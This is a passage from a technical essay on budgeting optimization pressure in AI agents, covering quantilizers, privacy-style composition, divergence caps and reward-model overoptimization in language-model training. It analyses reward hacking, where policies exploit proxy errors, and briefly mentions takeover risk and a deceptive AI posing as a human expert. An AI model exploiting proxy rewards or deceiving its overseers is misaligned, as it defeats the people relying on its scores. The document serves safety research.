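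The difference comes from the actions that the quantilizer drops. A mechanism with a two-sided cap on its privacy loss Z must satisfy E[e^(−Z)] = 1, which forces some outputs to have negative losses. For a quantilizer, the same average covers only the actions it takes, whose total probability under the base policy is q, so the average is q. A constant log ratio of ln(1/q) satisfies this. The dropped actions have log ratios of minus infinity, but the agent never takes them, so they don't offset the positive log ratios of the others.

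It is possible to calculate exactly how little a small δ helps. Let S be the event that all k actions come from the top fraction q. Its probability is 1 under the agent and q^k under the base policy. Any guarantee of the form Q(S) ≤ e^E B(S) + δ must therefore satisfy

1 ≤ e^E q^k + δ, or E ≥ k ln(1/q) − ln(1/(1 − δ)).

With δ = 5×10^−4, the last term is 0.0005 nats, whether the agent acts six times or six million times.

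### The best policy under a two-sided cap

To benefit from cancellation, an agent must sometimes take actions that it has made less likely. Suppose its operators cap the log ratio in both directions, so that for every action

e^(−ε) B(a) ≤ Q(a) ≤ e^ε B(a).

The agent can no longer drop an option altogether, because it must take even the lowest-rated actions at least e^(−ε) times as often as the base policy does.

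Under this cap, the policy with the highest expected proxy score has a cutoff. Every action scoring above the cutoff has its probability at the upper limit, and every action scoring below it has its probability at the lower limit. This follows from an exchange argument. If a higher-scoring action were below its upper limit while a lower-scoring one was above its lower limit, moving a little probability from the lower to the higher would raise the expected score without breaking either limit, so the best policy can't contain such a pair.

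Let t be the base policy's total probability of the actions above the cutoff. The agent's probabilities must add up to 1, so

t e^ε + (1 − t) e^(−ε) = 1, which gives t = 1/(1 + e^ε).

With probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the agent chooses from the top 1/(1 + e^ε) of the base policy's actions. Otherwise, it chooses from the rest. Within each group, it keeps the base policy's relative probabilities. With ε = ln 9, the top group is the best tenth. Software that answers complaints this way would send a refund 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the clerk and 100% for a 0.1-quantilizer.

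This is randomized response in another form. For an observer trying to tell whether the agent or the base policy made a decision, the only useful information is which group the action came from. The action is in the top group with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) under the agent and 1/(1 + e^ε) under the base policy, the same probabilities with which survey respondents with and without the trait answer "yes". Randomized response is the worst case for composition, so the policy that gains the most from a two-sided cap also uses up the budget as fast as any policy with that cap can.

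Optimal privacy mechanisms reach their caps in the same way. In *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014) studied which randomization preserves the most useful information when people randomize their own data before handing them over. For a broad class of usefulness measures, some optimal mechanism has only log ratios of ε, −ε or zero. When ε is small, a mechanism with two outputs is optimal.

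### From 1,380 decisions to 64,000

With ε = 0.01, the top group is the best 49.75% of the base policy's actions, and the agent chooses from it 50.25% of the time. By simple addition, a budget of 13.8 nats allows about 1,380 such decisions.

Advanced composition allows far more, but the operators must set aside part of their accepted risk for δ. If they split the one-in-a-thousand limit evenly, δ is 5×10^−4, and e^E times the base rate may be at most another 5×10^−4. That makes E = ln(5×10^5), or 13.1 nats. Smith's version of the theorem, which uses the exact mean loss of randomized response, then requires

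ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) ≤ 13.1.

At ε = 0.01, this holds for k up to about 64,000, where the first term is about 9.9 and the second about 3.2. Setting aside a different share for δ would hardly raise the count. The 2010 theorem has a larger second term, so it allows only about 46,700 decisions.

The catastrophe bound is still conservative. The exact composition formula of Kairouz and colleagues gives a valid δ for every E, and all of these (E, δ) pairs hold at once. For an event with a base probability of 10^−9, using the pair that gives the tightest bound raises the limit to about 84,500 decisions.

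For small ε, advanced composition limits kε² to about 6.4 here, so halving ε allows four times as many decisions. At ε = 0.5, advanced composition no longer has an advantage, since it allows 25 decisions and simple addition allows 27.

### What the decisions achieve

Allowing more decisions helps little if each one achieves almost nothing. To compare the policies, we assume that proxy scores under the base policy are independent and follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and that only the total score matters.

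A q-quantilizer's average score is φ(z)/q, where z is the cutoff and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve there. The two-sided policy's average score is φ(z)(e^ε − e^(−ε)), which is about 0.8ε for small ε. The table gives the totals over k decisions, and its last two columns compare them with √k, the standard deviation of the base policy's total.

| Policy | Decisions allowed | Average gain per decision | Total gain | Base policy's spread | Gain divided by spread |
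|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 6 | 1.75 | 10.5 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 19 | 0.80 | 15.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.99-quantilizer | 1,374 | 0.027 | 37 | 37 | 1.0 |
| Two-sided, ε = 0.01, by addition | 1,381 | 0.0080 | 11 | 37 | 0.3 |
| Two-sided, ε = 0.1, advanced composition | 644 | 0.080 | 51 | 25 | 2.0 |
| Two-sided, ε = 0.01, advanced composition | about 64,000 | 0.0080 | 510 | 253 | 2.0 |

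The mildest policy has the largest total gain, about 49 times that of the 0.1-quantilizer for the same accepted risk. A smaller ε would gain still more, because halving ε halves the gain per decision but allows four times as many decisions. A retailer that answers a million complaints a year, each of which matters a little, could benefit a great deal from a small ε.

The last column reverses the order. The base policy would match the 0.1-quantilizer's average total by luck about once in 116,000 runs of six decisions, but it would match the two-sided policy's total of 510 in about one run in 50. No choice of ε improves on this by much, because the ratio of gain to spread is about 0.8 times the square root of kε², and the theorem fixes kε². Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath found a similar rule for private surveys. When each answer is randomized with a small ε, n answers distinguish two hypotheses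 only about as well as ε²n unrandomized ones. By that measure, 64,000 decisions at ε = 0.01 amount to about six.

So a long run of very mild decisions can add up to a large total while the run as a whole remains fairly typical of the base policy. Because the run remains typical, the catastrophe bound holds, but the agent also can't achieve anything that the base policy achieves only by extraordinary luck.

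### Gain per nat

Among the quantilizers, the gain per nat of budget rises as the steps get milder, from 0.76 at q = 0.1 to 1.15 at q = 0.5, 1.85 at q = 0.9 and 2.68 at q = 0.99. A quantilizer that spends a small extra amount h of its budget on one decision drops the lowest-scoring fraction h of the actions it would still have taken. This raises its average score by h times the gap between the average and the cutoff. At q = 0.99 the cutoff is 2.35 below the average, so the agent drops very poor actions. The gap is only 0.47 at q = 0.1, where the actions it drops are almost as good as the ones it keeps.

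This advantage of small doses depends on the shape of the distribution. If scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the gap is always 1, and the gain per nat is the same for any dose. If the distribution has a long tail, the gap grows, and large doses gain more per nat. For example, if the share of actions scoring above s is 1/s² (for s of at least 1), six choices at q = 0.1 gain about 26 in total, while one choice at q = 10^−6 gains 1,998. An agent with such a proxy gains the most from its budget by making a single extreme choice, but a proxy is least likely to match the goal at extreme scores.

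Even when scores follow a bell curve, an agent that could rank whole runs in advance would do better than one that splits its budget across separate decisions. Quantilizing is optimal under a one-sided cap, so the best way to use 13.8 nats on a whole run is to make a single choice with q = 10^−6. This gains 4.95 times the base policy's spread, compared with 4.3 times for six separate choices at q = 0.1.

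Such a run is hard to find. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, describes building a quantilizer by sampling repeatedly from a model trained on human actions, and objects that this takes a lot of computation for a small advantage. Finding a run in the top millionth takes about a million sampled runs. Six separate choices at q = 0.1 take about ten samples each, or 60 in all. The two-sided policy with ε = 0.01 needs only about two samples per decision if it knows the cutoff.

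Very small doses can be hard to implement accurately. At ε = 0.01, the two-sided policy's entire benefit comes from choosing the better group 50.25% of the time instead of 49.75%. A system that learned its base policy from examples could easily have errors larger than half a percentage point, which would outweigh the benefit and might also break the cap. Carey notes that his quantilizers had access only to samples from the base distribution, and that the trained networks only approximated the intended policy.

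### When the harm is common enough to measure

All of these counts assume that the extra probability could go entirely to harmful runs. If the harm happens often enough to appear in records, a system can estimate where the probability goes and choose its cap accordingly. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy, a more strongly optimized one, and a record of which of the safe policy's actions broke a constraint. It estimates a candidate policy's risk by weighting each recorded action by how likely the candidate is to take it, relative to the safe policy.

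The method begins with candidates close to the safe policy and raises the cap on the likelihood ratio as long as the estimated risk, with a margin for error, stays within the user's tolerance. The system then draws actions and randomly rejects some so that the accepted ones respect the cap. In experiments on biomolecule design, a moderate limit on risk sometimes improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs.

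This approach can justify a much larger departure than a worst-case budget allows when most of the extra probability goes to harmless actions. It can't do so for a one-in-a-billion catastrophe, because a record of a million runs would almost certainly contain no example, and the estimate would be based entirely on the margin for error.

### Successes the base policy almost never reaches

Some goals don't consist of many small gains. One wrong step invalidates a proof, and a drug that fails its last safety test can't be sold. For such goals, dividing the work into small steps doesn't achieve more within the same budget.

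Suppose the base policy reaches some outcome F with probability p, and the agent is to reach it with probability one half. If the agent's total log ratio is at most D on every history, the composition theorem gives

1/2 = Q(F) ≤ e^D B(F) = e^D p,

so D must be at least ln(1/(2p)). The proof considers only the total, so the minimum is the same for one decision or a million. It is also attainable in principle. An agent that makes every successful history 1/(2p) times as likely, and scales down all the others equally, reaches probability one half at exactly this cost.

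Raising an outcome that has probability p = 10^−12 under the base policy to an even chance takes at least 26.9 nats, almost twice the budget of 13.8. That budget is enough only for outcomes that the base policy reaches at least once in two million runs.

For example, a chemistry project may require 40 correct choices. The base policy gets each one right half the time, so it succeeds with probability 2^−40, or about 10^−12. An agent with a budget of 13.8 nats could make 19 of the choices correctly for certain, use the remaining 0.65 nats to get a 20th right 95% of the time, and leave the other 20 to chance. Or it could divide the budget evenly and get each choice right with probability 0.706. Either way, it completes the project with a probability of about nine in ten million. If each correct choice had some value of its own, the first plan would clearly beat the base policy, averaging about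 30 correct choices instead of 20.

Advanced composition doesn't avoid this limit. Under a guarantee with a δ, the probability of F can exceed e^E p by at most δ. With E = 13.1 and δ = 5×10^−4, the agent's chance of a one-in-a-trillion success is at most about 0.05%. The cancellation that allows 64,000 decisions works by keeping very unlikely runs unlikely, including runs that end in a rare success.

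The budget applies equally to rare successes and rare catastrophes. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the example of a model that imitates an ordinary good person. Such a model is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Selecting harder among its outputs makes it more likely to solve those problems but weakens the guarantee against a takeover.

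A budget can permit the success and still prevent the catastrophe only if the catastrophe is much rarer under the base policy. Raising a success of base probability p to one half requires a factor of at least 1/(2p). The same factor could also raise the probability of a catastrophe from c to c/(2p). To keep that no higher than one in a thousand, the catastrophe must be at least 500 times rarer than the success. If the base policy succeeds once in a trillion runs, its chance of catastrophe must be no more than 2×10^−15, which nobody could verify by observation.

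### Choosing a base policy that succeeds more often

The best reply to this objection is that the operators could start from the habits of people who are good at the task, instead of a policy that almost always fails. If expert chemists complete the project in one attempt out of 100, raising this to an even chance means multiplying it by only 50, or 3.9 nats. The catastrophe bound then stays at or below one in a thousand as long as the experts' own catastrophe rate is at most 2×10^−5. About 150,000 attempts without a catastrophe would support that claim with 95% confidence. This is a lot of evidence, but some fields could have it.

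*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers an easy way to get such a policy, which is to prompt a language model to write as an extremely capable person. Changing the base policy helps only if there is separate evidence that the new one is safe. If the operators infer its safety from the old policy's, the change uses up part of the budget too. Restricting a distribution to a fraction r of its outcomes makes some of them up to 1/r times as likely. Raising the probability of success from 10^−12 to 10^−2 therefore requires an r of 10^−10 or less, which uses at least 23.0 nats. The final selection uses another 3.9 nats, which brings the total back to 26.9.

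That evidence may be unfavourable, since people who can achieve more can also do more damage. In the post's example, a model plays a biologist whose very beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely. The post also warns that a search among increasingly unlikely authors may find something that isn't human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, quantilizers do poorly when the base policy's ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value, and the actions of highly capable people may be closer to that case than a clerk's.

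One reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* answered that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimizers when the human data are in fact safe and the task doesn't require much selection, not to make models of human behaviour safer. *when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post about Taylor's proofs, sets a similar condition, that doing better than a human demonstrator by some small factor must be enough. It leaves open whether any task of great importance meets that condition. For a budget of 13.8 nats, the condition is that people already known to act safely succeed at the task at least once in two million attempts.

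## Which measure of optimization to budget

The catastrophe bounds so far depend on a cap on max divergence, but developers of language models usually track the KL divergence between a model and the version they started from. If an optimization budget could be measured in KL divergence, developers would already be doing much of the tracking it requires.

### KL divergence in language-model training

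In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's replies, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which reply people will prefer. They then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. The reward model is a proxy, and the language model as it was before this last stage, called the *reference model*, acts as the base policy. To keep the two versions close, developers usually maximize

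mean reward − β × KL(Q‖B),

where Q is the model in training, B is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 measure this divergence. Some developers leave the penalty out. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large projects from 2025 that trained reasoning models successfully without it, and calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage from a bad proxy without improving the proxy.

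KL divergence adds up across steps. When an agent and its base policy could both produce a history h, the environment's factors cancel from the ratio of its probabilities, which leaves

ln(Q(h)/B(h)) = Σ ln(Q(aᵢ | hᵢ)/B(aᵢ | hᵢ)).

The mean of the left side, over histories that the agent produces, is the KL divergence of the whole run. The mean of each term on the right, given the past hᵢ, is the KL divergence of that step. Therefore

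KL(Q‖B) = Σ E[KL(Q(· | hᵢ)‖B(· | hᵢ))],

where the mean E is over the pasts that the agent actually reaches. This *chain rule* is an exact equality, and it holds even if the agent decides how hard to optimize as it goes.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a single reply is already a series of steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual way to estimate the penalty, using the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for each token as it is written. Both models calculate these probabilities anyway. Adding up the log ratios over a reply and averaging the totals over many replies gives the KL divergence. A 500-token reply that averages 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats.

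### What ten nats allow

Suppose a budget caps the KL divergence of a run at 10 nats, and the base policy causes some catastrophe with probability b = 10^−9. Recording only whether the catastrophe happens is a form of post-processing, which can't increase the divergence. If the agent causes the catastrophe with probability x, then

x ln(x/b) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − b)) ≤ 10.

The largest x that satisfies this is about 0.52. An agent could come close to this limit by tossing a coin, causing the catastrophe on heads and following the base policy on tails, for a KL divergence of only 9.7 nats. The rarity of the catastrophe offers little protection because KL divergence grows only logarithmically as the base probability shrinks. If the base probability were a billion times smaller, 10 nats would still allow a catastrophe probability of about 0.25.

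The same grouping works for Rényi divergence. If the divergence of order α is at most D, then x^α b^(1−α) is at most e^((α−1)D), and solving for x gives

x ≤ (e^D b)^((α−1)/α).

At order 2, this bound is the square root of e^D b, the bound under a max-divergence cap. Privacy analysts usually convert a Rényi bound to ε and δ because, according to lecture notes from McMaster University, the Rényi bound has no direct meaning as a limit on an observer's errors. For a single event, this inequality makes the conversion unnecessary.

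The table gives the largest probability each measure allows under a cap of 10 nats. The last column gives the cap that would limit this probability to one in a thousand.

| Measure | Largest probability at 10 nats | Cap for a probability of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.52 | 0.013 nats |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 0.005 | 6.9 nats |
| Rényi divergence, order 10 | 0.00006 | 13.0 nats |
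| Max divergence | 0.00002 | 13.8 nats |

A KL budget can therefore control a rare catastrophe only if the budget is tiny. A quantilizer has the same divergence on every measure, so a KL cap of 0.013 nats would limit it to a single choice with q = 0.987, while the max-divergence cap allows q = 10^−6. The two-sided policy with ε = 0.01 would use up the same KL cap after 256 decisions, whereas advanced composition allowed it about 64,000.

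### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also optimize without further training, by drawing n replies from the reference model and returning the one with the highest proxy score. To see how far this *best-of-n* policy departs from the reference model, give each reply a rank u, which is the share of the reference model's probability that lies on lower-scoring replies. If there are no ties, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference model. The highest of n draws has density n u^(n−1), so the largest ratio is n, for replies at the very top. The mean log ratio is

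KL = ∫ n u^(n−1) ln(n u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that this expression remains an upper bound under conditions that allow ties. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with the exact divergence, which can level off while the expression keeps growing. For example, if the reference model has only two equally likely replies, the exact divergence never exceeds ln 2, however large n is.

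Best-of-n is much safer than its KL divergence alone indicates. With n = 22,026, the KL divergence is about 9 nats, and a cap at that level would let a one-in-a-billion harm reach a probability of 0.47. But best-of-n multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most n, so the harm's probability can't exceed about 0.00002.

The next table compares best-of-n with a 1/n-quantilizer, again assuming that proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution under the base policy. The last row shows the policy with the highest mean score for a given KL divergence. This policy multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

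| Policy | Mean score | KL | Rényi, order 2 | Max divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 1.66 | 2.30 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1.75 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 3.92 | 4.61 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 2.67 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Exponential weighting | 1.67 | 1.40 | 2.81 | infinite |

Which policy looks best depends on the measure. For the same max divergence, and so the same guarantee against rare harm, the quantilizer scores higher than best-of-n. For the same KL divergence, exponential weighting beats best-of-10, but it puts no finite cap on how much likelier the top replies become.

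The log ratio of a best-of-n choice also varies, so allowing a small δ helps, although it doesn't help for a quantilizer. For n = 2, the log ratio is at most 0.69 but averages only 0.19. With the 13.8-nat budget and the even split of risk used earlier, calculating from the distribution of the total log ratio allows 29 best-of-2 decisions, while adding up the maximums allows 19. The 29 decisions have a total gain of about 16.4, slightly more than the 15.2 from 19 quantilizer choices at q = 0.5.

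Best-of-n has the drawback that drawing more samples always means optimizing harder. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, separate the number of samples from the strength of optimization. They penalize a policy for the part of its probability that exceeds M times the reference model's. This excess is the δ of the (ε, δ) standard with e^ε = M, taken in one direction. They prove that the best policy under their penalty samples from the top 1/M of replies by proxy score, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/M. In practice, the system draws N replies and returns a random one from the top N/M. With M = 10 and N = 1,000, it picks one of the top 100. However large N is, no reply becomes more than M times as likely as it was under the reference model.

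Sriraman and Block's guarantee concerns the *win rate*, which is how often people would prefer the chosen reply to an ordinary one. If the proxy misjudges a fraction e of pairs of ordinary replies, these errors lower the win rate by at most about M × e, for the same reason that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. But a disastrous reply lowers the win rate no more than any other losing reply, so a good win rate is little evidence about rare harm.

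### How much a KL budget can gain

KL divergence is better suited to limiting average scores. For any function f of the outcome,

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖B) + ln E_B[e^f],

where the subscripts show which policy produces the outcomes. The right side minus the left is the KL divergence of Q from a reweighted base policy, with probabilities proportional to B × e^f, and KL divergence is never negative. Now let f be t times the amount by which the score exceeds its base average. If the scores are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives a gain of at most KL/t + tσ²/2, and the best choice of t makes this

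gain ≤ √(2σ² × KL).

Mroueh notes that no algorithm can exceed this ceiling, because the ceiling depends only on the tails of the scores under the reference model. With a budget of 13.8 nats, the gain is at most 5.26 standard deviations, and the best single choice under a max-divergence cap, with q = 10^−6, achieves 4.95.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the exact gain in mean reward over the reference model for the policy that maximizes mean reward minus β times the KL divergence. The gain is β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. To derive this, take the log ratio of the policy to the reference model, which is the reward divided by β, minus a constant. Its mean under the policy minus its mean under the reference model is the sum of the two divergences. The constant cancels in this subtraction, so the sum also equals the gain divided by β.

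All of these results apply to whichever score the system optimizes. How much the true goal improves depends on the errors in the proxy.

### Measured curves of true and proxy reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

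The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

d(a − cd) for best-of-n and d(a − c ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and c depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the first form from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. According to this form, the gold score returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second form also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

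Two of the results from 2022 are evidence against using KL divergence as a common unit of optimization. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so a given number of nats meant different amounts of optimization. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare methods, and add that a small, well-aimed change could greatly alter behaviour within a small KL budget. The KL penalty also did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings.

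A larger set of human comparisons can justify a larger budget, but only slightly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model replies whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed. They prove that a policy with a KL budget of K, trained on M comparisons, can gain at most

σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the policy knows nothing useful about any others. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore justifies at most about 2.3 extra nats.

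Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies each. The peak gold score grew roughly with √(ln M), which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%, but ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the smallest proxy's results barely distinguish the two logarithmic forms. The predicted form fit the larger proxies' results better. As in 2022, the judge was another model rather than a person.

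Other researchers try to stop at the peak or move it further out. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a decline is inevitable for imperfect proxies, and presents HedgeTune, a method for finding the best amount of selection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n on GSM8k, a set of mathematics problems, rose and then fell as n increased. When replies that looked atypical were given lower scores, accuracy kept improving with n.

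These experiments measure average quality. A budget set at the peak of the gold score may suit ordinary performance and still permit a catastrophe too rare to affect the average.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The square-root ceiling fails if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that some policy then achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

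When scores are long-tailed, a policy with a small KL divergence from the base policy can have a much higher mean score. In the example from the previous section, the share of actions scoring above s is 1/s², and the average score is 2. Suppose an agent follows the base policy except that, with probability one in 10,000, it takes an action that scores above a million. Such actions have a probability of 10^−12 under the base policy. The agent's KL divergence is only 0.0017 nats, but these actions score two million on average, so the mean score rises by about 200. If the agent instead takes an action that scores above a billion with probability one in a million, the mean rises by about 2,000 and the KL divergence falls to 0.00003 nats. This happens because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of an action's rarity, while the score grows much faster.

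This gain may not be real. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value of actions has a light tail, its average approaches the base policy's as the KL divergence approaches zero, so the enormous proxy score is almost entirely error. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the KL penalty increases the true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper bound.

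A max-divergence cap prevents the explosion in the proxy score. If scores are never negative, the mean score is at most e^D times the base average, so a cap of 0.0017 nats would let it rise only from 2 to about 2.003. But the cap does not guarantee that the true value rises. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that chooses at random among the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value falls back to the base level as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q can therefore use up a large budget without improving the average true value.

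It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues used two open-source reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 replies from a language model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores, but using the best of them 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The researchers warn that errors in future reward signals could have heavy tails, since many real-world quantities do, and they doubt that errors are independent of true value. Their theorem implies that a KL penalty does not rule out the bad policies, but not that training will find them.

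### Rényi and chi-squared penalties

A penalty that gives more weight to large ratios is a natural remedy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, work out the best policy under a cap on Rényi divergence of order α. Unless the cap is loose enough to allow pure maximization, the policy drops every reply that scores below some threshold t. It multiplies the probability of each remaining reply by a factor proportional to

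(score − t)^(1/(α−1)).

At order 2, the factor grows linearly with the score. As α increases, the exponent approaches zero and the factor becomes the same for every reply above the threshold, which gives the quantilizer. A KL cap, at the other end of the family, gives exponential weighting.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi cap keeps the average proxy score finite for a broad class of heavy tails, but the class excludes the 1/s² example. By Hölder's inequality, a cap of order α limits the average if the scores have a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). At order 2, this condition requires a finite variance. The example's variance is infinite, so an agent could still raise its average score without limit under that cap. A cap of order 3 would limit the average in this example, and a cap on max divergence requires only that the scores have a finite average.

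Zhang and colleagues trained language models on rewards whose tails they had made heavier, and on rewards that particular token sequences could exploit. In both settings, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced extreme scores and kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did. The researchers stress that common open-source reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the experiments demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

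*Chi-squared divergence* is the mean squared departure of the ratio from 1, and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is ln(1 + chi-squared). *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) cites 2025 work in which a mixed KL and chi-squared penalty reduced overoptimization more than KL alone. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) shows that under the best policy for such a penalty, the ratio plus its logarithm equals the scaled score minus a constant. If that difference is 20, the ratio is about 17. With a KL penalty alone, the logarithm by itself equals the difference, so the ratio would be about 485 million.

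The evidence on ordinary performance is mixed. Sriraman and Block report that a well-tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed a chi-squared variant in earlier experiments, and they prove that the variant can do arbitrarily worse on win rate. These comparisons do not test protection against rare harm, which is the main reason to use the stricter measures.

### Estimating one measure and enforcing another

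Developers can estimate KL divergence from an ordinary sample of replies because it is the mean of log ratios that typically vary little. For best-of-n, the standard deviation of these log ratios is always below 1, so 10,000 replies give the mean to within about 0.01 nats. The stricter measures depend on ratios that a sample may never contain. Suppose an agent takes some action with probability one in 10,000 that the base policy takes with probability one in a billion, and otherwise acts like the base policy. Its KL divergence is 0.001 nats, its Rényi divergence of order 2 is 2.4, and its max divergence is 11.5. A sample of 1,000 decisions has a 90% chance of missing the action, and all three estimates would then be close to zero.

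But a system can enforce a max-divergence cap without estimating anything. Best-of-n does so by limiting n, and Sriraman and Block's sampler does so through M. A third way follows from the composition theorem for decisions. A language model calculates a probability for every next token, so a system that runs both the optimized model and the reference model can find the exact largest ratio of optimized to reference probability at each step. It can reduce any ratio whose log exceeds the remaining budget, draw the token, and deduct that token's actual log ratio. No complete reply is then more than e^D times as likely as under the reference model, even if training has moved the optimized model much further away.

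The operators can still monitor this system with KL divergence, which measures how much of the budget a typical reply uses. If harm can build up over a series of replies, the cap must cover the whole series. A budget of 13.8 nats spread evenly over 100 replies of 500 tokens leaves less than 0.0003 nats per token.

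## Harm that adds up across steps and budgets for risk itself

Spreading 13.8 nats over 100 replies leaves almost nothing for each token because the budget has to cover harm that depends on all the replies together. But many harms depend on only one decision at a time, and for these the factor in the cost guarantee stays the same however many decisions an agent makes.

### One run of ten replies, four kinds of harm

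Suppose the retailer screens complaints with ten fraud checks, and each of ten replies gives a chance to explain a different check. The clerk explains the check in half of the replies, at random. Customers rate those replies higher, so a 0.5-quantilizer explains the check every time. The table shows how much worse the quantilizer's behaviour is than the clerk's under four assumptions about the harm.

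| What causes the harm | Clerk | 0.5-quantilizer | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each check that becomes known costs £5 | £25 expected | £50 | 2 |
| Each pair of known checks costs £5 | £56 expected | £225 | 4 |
| A fraudster needs at least eight checks | 5.5% chance | certain | 18 |
| A fraudster needs all ten checks | 0.1% chance | certain | 1,024 |

The agent behaves identically in all four rows. The factor is 1/q in the first row and q^(−10) in the last, where ten innocent explanations make up a complete guide to fraud. The third row has a much smaller factor than the last because the clerk already completes a plan fairly often when it still works with two parts missing.

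The first row is an example of a general rule. Let cᵢ be the cost of decision i, and suppose it depends only on the situation and the action at that step. If earlier actions don't affect later situations, each situation is as likely under the agent as under the base policy. The guarantee for one decision then applies to each cost separately, and because means add,

E_Q[c₁ + … + cₖ] ≤ (1/q) E_B[c₁ + … + cₖ]

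for any number of decisions k. If q varies, the factor is the largest 1/q. Taylor's 2015 work on quantilizers considers a case of this kind, a sequence of independent games in which both the score and the cost add up across games. By the same reasoning, if the total cost is a sum of terms that each depend on at most m decisions, the factor is at most q^(−m), as in the second row, where m = 2.

This corresponds to parallel composition in differential privacy. Each piece of harm comes from only one decision, just as each person's data enter only one computation.

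The rule greatly affects how long an agent may run. If each decision carries a separate one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe under the base policy, a 0.1-quantilizer can make 100,000 decisions before the bound on the total risk reaches one in a thousand. If the one-in-a-billion risk belongs to the run as a whole and may depend on every step, the limit is six decisions, as calculated earlier.

The rule also changes which policy is best. With normally distributed scores, making ten separate choices at q = 0.1 gains about 17.5 standard deviations of a single score, while choosing once from the top tenth of whole runs gains about 5.5. Both policies multiply additive harm by at most ten, so separate choices are clearly better if all harm is additive. For other kinds of harm, only choosing among whole runs keeps the factor to at most ten.

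Real tasks usually involve both kinds. In its announcement of Taylor's paper, MIRI gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, which accidentally causes a crash. The fees on its trades are additive, but the crash may depend on thousands of trades that would each have been harmless alone.

### Quantilal policies and the time spent in each state

The additive rule fails if an agent's actions change the situations it faces later. For example, a generous refund may bring the same customer back with a larger claim. The expected cost at step i may then be up to q^(−i) times the base policy's, because i decisions have affected it.

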